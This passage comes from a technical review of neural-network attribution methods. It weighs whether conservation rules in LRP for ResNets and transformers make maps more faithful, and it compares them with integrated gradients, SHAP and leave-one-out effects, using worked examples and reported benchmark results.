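- LIME's result depended on the algorithm that divided the image into regions. It failed with one algorithm and passed with two others.
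- Grad-CAM passed for positive contributions only, compared with a smoothed version of the correct map.

Integrated gradients passes the test when the baseline is the true background colour and fails when it is black, although both maps satisfy completeness. A pixel that equals the baseline always scores zero, so the background-colour baseline keeps every background pixel out of the map, while a black baseline lets background pixels receive scores.

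A known answer also lets us check removal tests. Zhang and colleagues ranked attribution methods by their agreement with the correct map, and then by insertion, deletion and sensitivity-n. They did this for a version of the network that ignores colours it was not designed for, and for a version with extra neurons that respond to such colours and affect the counts through random connections. The extra neurons imitate a trained network's unpredictable response to strange images. The table gives the rank correlation between each test's ranking and the correct one.

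| Removal test | Network ignores unfamiliar colours | Network responds to unfamiliar colours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Insertion | 0.42 | 0.02 |
| Deletion | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Sensitivity-n | 0.81 | 0.65 |

When the network responded unpredictably to unfamiliar colours, every test became less accurate, and insertion's ranking became unrelated to the correct one. This supports the suspicion that strange images distort removal tests. Strange images cannot be the only problem, though, because insertion's ranking had a correlation of only 0.42 with the correct one even when the network ignored unfamiliar colours.

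### From small benchmarks to large networks

Yang and Kim argue that a method that fails an easy test will probably fail harder ones too. This is convincing if the cause of the failure also exists in larger networks. A black baseline, for example, can cause errors in any photograph where black doesn't mean something is absent.

A failure on such a test is less convincing if its cause is peculiar to the small network. In the colour counter, the neuron equals_5 rises from 0 at x = 4 to 1 at x = 5, then falls back to 0 at x = 6. It has no well-defined slope at x = 5, so a gradient there does little to explain why the neuron is on. A trained network is unlikely to respond to one brightness value out of 256 and ignore its neighbours. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their network does not fully resemble a trained one, and they did not study transformers.

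Rankings can also change with the images. The edge filters that did well on shapes in smoothed noise failed in the examples that Gjølbye and colleagues show from a second benchmark, brain scans with artificial lesions. The lesions have less distinct edges than the T and L shapes, and the surrounding anatomy is more complicated than noise.

Grad-CAM's rank changes even more, from one of the two worst methods on CLEVR-XAI to the best pixel map on BAM. Resolution may explain part of the difference, since BAM's objects are a third to a half the size of the scene, while many CLEVR objects are small. Integrated gradients came third on CLEVR-XAI, behind two versions of LRP, but often highlighted irrelevant objects on BAM. SHAP led on the coin-flip labels, but the related method DeepSHAP mixed up positive and negative contributions in the colour counter. The evidence for LRP comes mainly from CLEVR-XAI,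 where the winning version used the z+ rule in every hidden layer.

Anyone planning to use maps on a particular network can avoid part of this uncertainty by testing them on a similar network. Zhou and colleagues recommend training networks that are certain to use a known feature and checking that the planned method highlights it. For a chest X-ray classifier, a hospital could shuffle the labels of its own images, add a small mark to those now labelled positive, and train the same type of network on the altered dataset. If the maps don't highlight the mark, they are a poor way to check whether the real classifier relies on a similar one. If they do, they may still miss a fainter mark or a different kind of cue, so the hospital would have to repeat the test for each kind of artefact it considers likely.

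## Whether restoring conservation makes maps more faithful

In a ReLU network without biases, gradient×input conserves relevance automatically. Residual networks and transformers contain operations that need their own rules. Several research groups found places where relevance was lost or added, wrote new rules to correct this, and reported better maps. This is the strongest practical argument for conservation, because researchers can use a wrong total to detect faults that are hard to see in the map. But the new rules changed more than the total, so the improvement may have another cause.

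### Skip connections

Each block of a residual network (ResNet) computes a correction F(x) to its input x, and the skip connection adds x back, so the next block receives x + F(x). When relevance passes back from the logit to the pixels, a rule has to divide the relevance of this sum between x and F(x). If a program sends the full amount to both, the total doubles at every block. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, so the pixel scores would sum to 2¹⁶ = 65,536 times the logit.

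In *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation with Conservation Property for ResNet*, Otsuki and colleagues (2024) divide relevance between the skip connection and the correction in proportion to what each contributed to their sum. If the skip connection supplied 3 and the correction supplied 1, a relevance of 8 is split into 6 and 2. They checked that the relevance then summed to the network's output.

An equal split, 4 and 4, would also conserve relevance. But if the other rules stay the same, its map differs from the one produced by sending 8 down both routes only by a factor of 65,536, because every path from the logit to the pixels crosses all 16 sums. The two maps rank the pixels identically, so no removal test based on the ranking could tell them apart, even though only one conserves the logit. Both also give the weaker route as much relevance as the stronger one. The proportional split avoids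 this by using information about the two routes, which is a reason to expect a better map whatever the total.

### Layer normalisation

Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, applied gradient×input to transformers one component at a time and found that layer normalisation and attention break conservation.

Layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, takes a list of neuron outputs, subtracts their mean, and divides by their standard deviation. Doubling every number in the list leaves the result unchanged. In a bias-free ReLU network, doubling the input doubles the logit, which is why gradient×input sums to the logit there. After LayerNorm, doubling the input changes nothing, so the scores sum to zero. More precisely, the fraction of relevance that survives is

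ε / (Var + ε)

where Var is the variance of the list and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. With a variance of 1 and an ε of one millionth, about one millionth of the relevance gets through.

Ali and colleagues restore conservation by treating LayerNorm's standard deviation as a constant during the backward pass. This makes LayerNorm a linear operation, so the usual LRP rule for linear layers conserves relevance. The change takes one extra command, which stops the gradient from flowing through the standard deviation.

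In this example, the inputs are 0, 6, 6 and 8, which have a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. The logit is the last normalised value, (8 − 5)/3 = 1. The table compares some possible scores with the measured effect of setting each input to zero.

| Scores | First input (0) | Second input (6) | Third input (6) | Fourth input (8) | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | 0 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
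| With the repair | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Missing unit given to the first input | 1 | −0.67 | −0.67 | 1.33 | 1 |
| Drop when set to zero | 0 | −0.26 | −0.26 | 2 | 1.48 |

The repair brings every non-zero score closer to the measured effect. Giving the missing unit to the first input also restores the total, but makes the map worse, because that input is already zero and removing it changes nothing.

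The total relevance at each component still matters, even when the sum at the pixels is correct. Many vision transformers place LayerNorm at the start of a branch that a skip connection bypasses. The relevance in the branch then sums to almost nothing, while the relevance on the skip connection remains intact. Rescaling the finished map can't correct this imbalance, because only the branch loses relevance. Conservation at every layer would prevent it.

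### Attention

An attention head computes a weighted average of the patches' values. To set the weights, it compares a query from one patch with a key from each patch, and a softmax turns the match scores into weights that sum to 1. A patch can therefore affect the output through its own value and through the weights.

Gradient×input counts both effects, so their sum usually differs from the head's output. Ali and colleagues showed that, under simplifying assumptions, the difference is twice the covariance between the match scores and the values, multiplied by the gradient above, so relevance can appear or disappear depending on the sign. Their repair holds the weights constant, so relevance flows only through the values and the query receives none. Later papers call the method with both repairs CP-LRP, where CP stands for conservative propagation.

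Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object that this leaves out part of the computation. AttnLRP, which the LXT library implements, sends relevance through the weights as well. When two numbers are multiplied, each gets half of the product's relevance. This is also their Shapley value with a baseline of zero, since the product is zero if either number is missing. For the softmax, with inputs x_i, outputs s_i and incoming relevance R_i, the rule is

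relevance of x_i = x_i · (R_i − s_i · Σ_j R_j)

This rule comes from a first-order Taylor expansion at the current input, and it doesn't pass on all the relevance. Achtibat and colleagues defend the loss. When all n inputs of a softmax are zero, each output is still 1/n, so part of the output isn't due to any input, much like a bias. Assigning that part to the inputs anyway can give relevance to an input of zero, and a rule in the next layer down that divides by this zero becomes unstable. They left two earlier versions of LRP out of their comparison because of such instabilities.

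An attention head with two patches shows how the methods differ. Suppose the patches have values 2 and 0, the query is 1, and each match score is the patch's value times the query. The attention weights are then 0.88 and 0.12, and the output is 1.76. Every method gives the patch with value 0 a score of zero, so the table omits it.

| Scores | Patch with value 2 | Query | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
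| Gradient×input | 2.18 | 0.42 | 2.60 |
| CP-LRP | 1.76 | 0 | 1.76 |
| AttnLRP | 0.99 | 0.10 | 1.09 |
| Drop when set to zero | 1.76 | 0.76 | 2.52 |

In this example, CP-LRP is the only method that conserves the output. It is also the only one that assigns no relevance to the query, even though removing the query would lower the output by 0.76. AttnLRP assigns the query some relevance but loses 38 percent of the total relevance in the softmax.

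### Relevance for positions

A transformer can't use a patch's position in the image unless it receives that position separately. A common way to supply it is to add a list of numbers, called a positional encoding, to the list representing the patch's content. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) point out that earlier versions of LRP for transformers gave positions no relevance of their own, and prove that this omission breaks conservation when the encoding enters at the input.

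Their rule divides the relevance of each sum between content and position in proportion to what each contributes. If the content contributes 3 and the position contributes 1, and the sum has a relevance of 8, the content gets 6 and the position gets 2. A map of the content alone would leave out the position's 2. For networks that instead rotate the queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, their method collects positional relevance separately at every layer.

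Whether relevance is missing depends on what counts as the input. Ali and colleagues stopped propagating relevance at the sum of content and position, where all 8 units are still present. The new rule separates the relevance of content from that of position, but the total at the sum needed no correction.

Bakish and colleagues report better results than AttnLRP on removal and segmentation tests with DeiT, a vision transformer, and on language tasks. But their final map doesn't conserve relevance, because it adds up only the positive scores. If a patch has content scores of 5 and −3 and positional scores of 1 and −1, its relevance is 2 but its score in the map is 6. They also found that positional relevance alone sometimes beat established methods. That suggests the positions contain useful information, but conservation can't explain the result, because a map of positional relevance alone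 leaves out the content's share of the logit.

### What the ablations isolate

Ali and colleagues tested the two repairs separately in an ablation, which removes one part of a method at a time to find out how much each part contributes. They started with a blank input, restored the most relevant words or image patches first, and measured the area under the curve of the correct class's probability, where higher is better. SST-2 and IMDB are collections of film reviews, and the digits are handwritten and divided into patches.

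| Method | SST-2 | IMDB | Digits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random order | 0.664 | 0.673 | 0.324 |
| Gradient×input | 0.847 | 0.920 | 0.942 |
| Attention repair only | 0.855 | 0.911 | 0.942 |
| LayerNorm repair only | 0.907 | 0.935 | 0.947 |
| Both repairs | 0.908 | 0.939 | 0.948 |

The two repairs together beat gradient×input on all nine datasets, and again in a second test that removed the least relevant parts first. Most of the gain on SST-2 came from repairing LayerNorm, where almost all relevance is lost. This fits the idea that large breaks in conservation make a map less faithful. The attention repair alone did little and made the result on IMDB slightly worse.

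For the digits, the only images in the study, repairing a large break in conservation brought little benefit. Before the repairs, the gradient×input scores usually had a lower sum when the network's output was higher. With both repairs, the sums followed the output closely, but the score for how well the method ordered the patches rose only from 0.942 to 0.948.

Both repairs change more than conservation, because treating the attention weights or the standard deviation as constant also removes gradient terms that can be noisy. A better-controlled experiment would change only each component's total relevance and keep the proportions in which it is divided among the component's inputs.

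The effects of noise and conservation are easier to separate in Achtibat and colleagues' image results. They tested attribution methods on the vision transformer ViT-B-16 with ImageNet photographs. For each map, they removed patches from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two resulting curves. A larger area indicates a more faithful map.

| Method | Designed to make scores add up? | Score |
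| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient×input | No, on a transformer | 0.80 |
| Integrated gradients | Yes | 1.54 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-ε | Yes, apart from biases and ε | 2.53 |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | No | 2.60 |
| KernelSHAP | Yes | 4.71 |
| CP-LRP with LRP-γ | Yes, apart from biases and ε | 6.06 |
| AttnLRP with LRP-γ | Not in the softmax | 6.19 |

Replacing LRP-ε with LRP-γ in the linear layers raised CP-LRP's score from 2.53 to 6.06. Both versions are meant to conserve relevance, but LRP-γ favours positive contributions and so reduces noise. Sending relevance through the softmax, which does not strictly conserve it, added another 0.13. Most of the total gain (3.53 of 3.66) therefore came from a change that did not restore conservation. Achtibat and colleagues note that the value of γ remains crucial for vision transformers.

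Integrated gradients satisfies completeness on any of these networks without repair, apart from the error in approximating its integral with 20 steps, but it scored much lower than CP-LRP. Gradient-weighted attention rollout scored slightly higher than CP-LRP with LRP-ε, although its scores are not constrained to sum to the logit.

Achtibat and colleagues didn't use LRP-γ on language models, so it can't explain the results there. AttnLRP, which conserves relevance less strictly than CP-LRP, again did better. On LLaMA 2-7b, it scored 2.50 to CP-LRP's 1.72 for film reviews and 10.93 to 7.85 for predicting the next word of Wikipedia text. Some of the difference may come from other components, however, and implementations of CP-LRP vary. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early implementations applied LRP rules only inside the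 attention blocks and left out the activation functions elsewhere.

### A rule that creates relevance on purpose

Vukadin, Afrić and colleagues (2024), in *Advancing Attribution-Based Neural Network Explainability through Relative Absolute Magnitude Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, depart from conservation further. Their rule, absLRP, passes relevance only through positive contributions, as the z+ rule does, but divides by the size of the neuron's whole sum:

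R_j = Σ_k z_jk⁺ / (|z_k| + ε) · R_k

They argue that the z+ rule hides large differences between neurons. In their example, both inputs are 1 and the output is the sum of two neurons:

h1 = ReLU(2·x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(−5·x1 + 6·x2)

Both neurons output 1, so the output is 2 and the z+ rule gives the map (1, 1). But h2's output comes from much larger contributions that offset each other. If each neuron starts with a relevance of 1, absLRP gives (2, 6), so x2 gets three quarters of the relevance and the total is four times the output.

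Neither map is a good guide to the effect of removing an input. Setting x1 to zero raises the output from 2 to 6, because it removes the −5 from h2, yet both rules assign x1 positive relevance. Gradient×input gives (−3, 5), which correctly shows that x1 lowers the output.

AbsLRP doesn't start from the logit either. To make the map specific to a class, it assigns 1 to the target class and −1/N to every other class, where N is the number of classes. With 1,000 classes, these starting values sum to 0.001, whatever the logit is.

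Vukadin and colleagues report better maps than existing methods produce on VGG, ResNet-50 and ViT-Base. This is evidence that a method can do well without conserving relevance, but weaker evidence that its maps are faithful, because part of the evaluation is a score they designed. The score combines agreement with a gradient-based map, stability under masking, and the ability to find one image in a mosaic of four. The mosaic test directly rewards the method's class-specific starting values.

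### Relevance and measured effects

Removal curves test the order of the scores. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) instead compares the scores with leave-one-out effects, the changes in output when each input is removed alone.

LRP-0 and leave-one-out agree on linear models but not on products. The rule that gives each factor half of the relevance adds a further problem. Let the output be x1·x2·x3, with inputs 2, 3 and 4. A network can compute this as (x1·x2)·x3 or x1·(x2·x3).

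| Calculation | x1 | x2 | x3 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (x1·x2)·x3 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| x1·(x2·x3) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, either way | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

Both relevance maps conserve the output of 24, but moving a pair of brackets swaps the scores of x1 and x3. No conserving map could match the sizes of the leave-one-out effects, because those effects sum to 72, but it could match their proportions by giving each input 8, as the Shapley value does.

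You and colleagues looked for this effect in small attention networks without a softmax, trained on handwritten digits. Two versions computed the same function but multiplied their matrices in a different order. Their relevance scores were not perfectly correlated, and the scores' agreement with the leave-one-out effects was inconsistent. The result may not carry over to ordinary attention, where the softmax between the two multiplications prevents this exact rearrangement.

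You et al. then compared CP-LRP with AttnLRP on BERT, using film reviews. CP-LRP agreed better with the leave-one-out effects, even though AttnLRP did better on insertion and deletion. Skipping the softmax helped most in the middle and later layers, while AttnLRP's treatment could be better in the early ones.

CP-LRP loses no relevance in the softmax, but its better agreement doesn't show that conservation was responsible, because CP-LRP also avoids errors in the softmax rule by ignoring the softmax. You et al. suspect that these errors explain the difference. If all the match scores are equal, the softmax gives every word the same weight by default, and the rule may spread relevance over words that did nothing. If the match scores are large but similar, removing a single word can change the weights a great deal, and a linear approximation at the current input will miss this.

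### Features inside a language model

Researchers can ask the same question inside a network by altering one internal feature and measuring the effect. Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a language model, in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activity of one layer as a long list of features, most of which are zero at any given time. People can often interpret these features, for example as "words about cold places". The autoencoder had 32,768 features, and the main comparison used 116 that were active often enough and had a non-zero weight in a sentiment classifier.

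They trained two such classifiers, called probes, to use the features to tell positive film reviews from negative ones. One probe was linear and the other had a hidden layer of 32 neurons. They then used SHAP and integrated gradients to assign each feature a share of the probe's output. The software checked SHAP's sums for the second probe, so an incorrect total is unlikely to explain what followed.

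To measure each feature's effect, the researchers raised one feature at a time at the last word of a sentence and recorded how the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. Importance is the size of this change, and direction also includes its sign. The table gives rank correlations between the attribution scores and the measured effects, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none.

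| Probe and scores | Importance | Direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Linear, SHAP and integrated gradients (identical) | 0.26 | −0.05 |
| Linear, the probe's own weights | 0.10 | 0.41 |
| Hidden layer, SHAP | 0.28 | −0.16 |
| Hidden layer, integrated gradients | 0.28 | −0.05 |

SHAP and integrated gradients had some success identifying which features mattered, but almost none identifying whether a feature made the model more positive or more negative. None of their correlations for direction differed significantly from zero. The linear probe's weights, which don't sum to any particular value, did much better on direction. For the probe with a hidden layer, correlations between SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient×input ranged from 0.42 to 0.80, so agreement between attribution methods did not guarantee agreement with the measured effects.

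SHAP may still have described the probes correctly, because it explained a probe while the interventions changed the language model, and the two may use the same feature differently. A probe can rely on a feature that correlates with positive reviews even if it has no effect on the model's next word. The scores were also averages over 2,000 sentences. When Xie and Al-Moubayed scored each sentence separately and considered only active features, the correlation for direction became positive, but it was only 0.14 for the linear probe and 0.09 for the other.

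Xie and Al-Moubayed also edited sentences so that they knew where the change in sentiment came from. When they added a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence, SHAP separated the features that had changed from randomly chosen ones with a score of 0.79, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When they deleted the only sentiment word from a sentence, the score was 0.52. These deletions moved the model's output in the expected direction 77 percent of the time, but SHAP could hardly locate the features that had changed. The researchers suggest that deleting a word changes many features slightly, with no single change large enough to detect.
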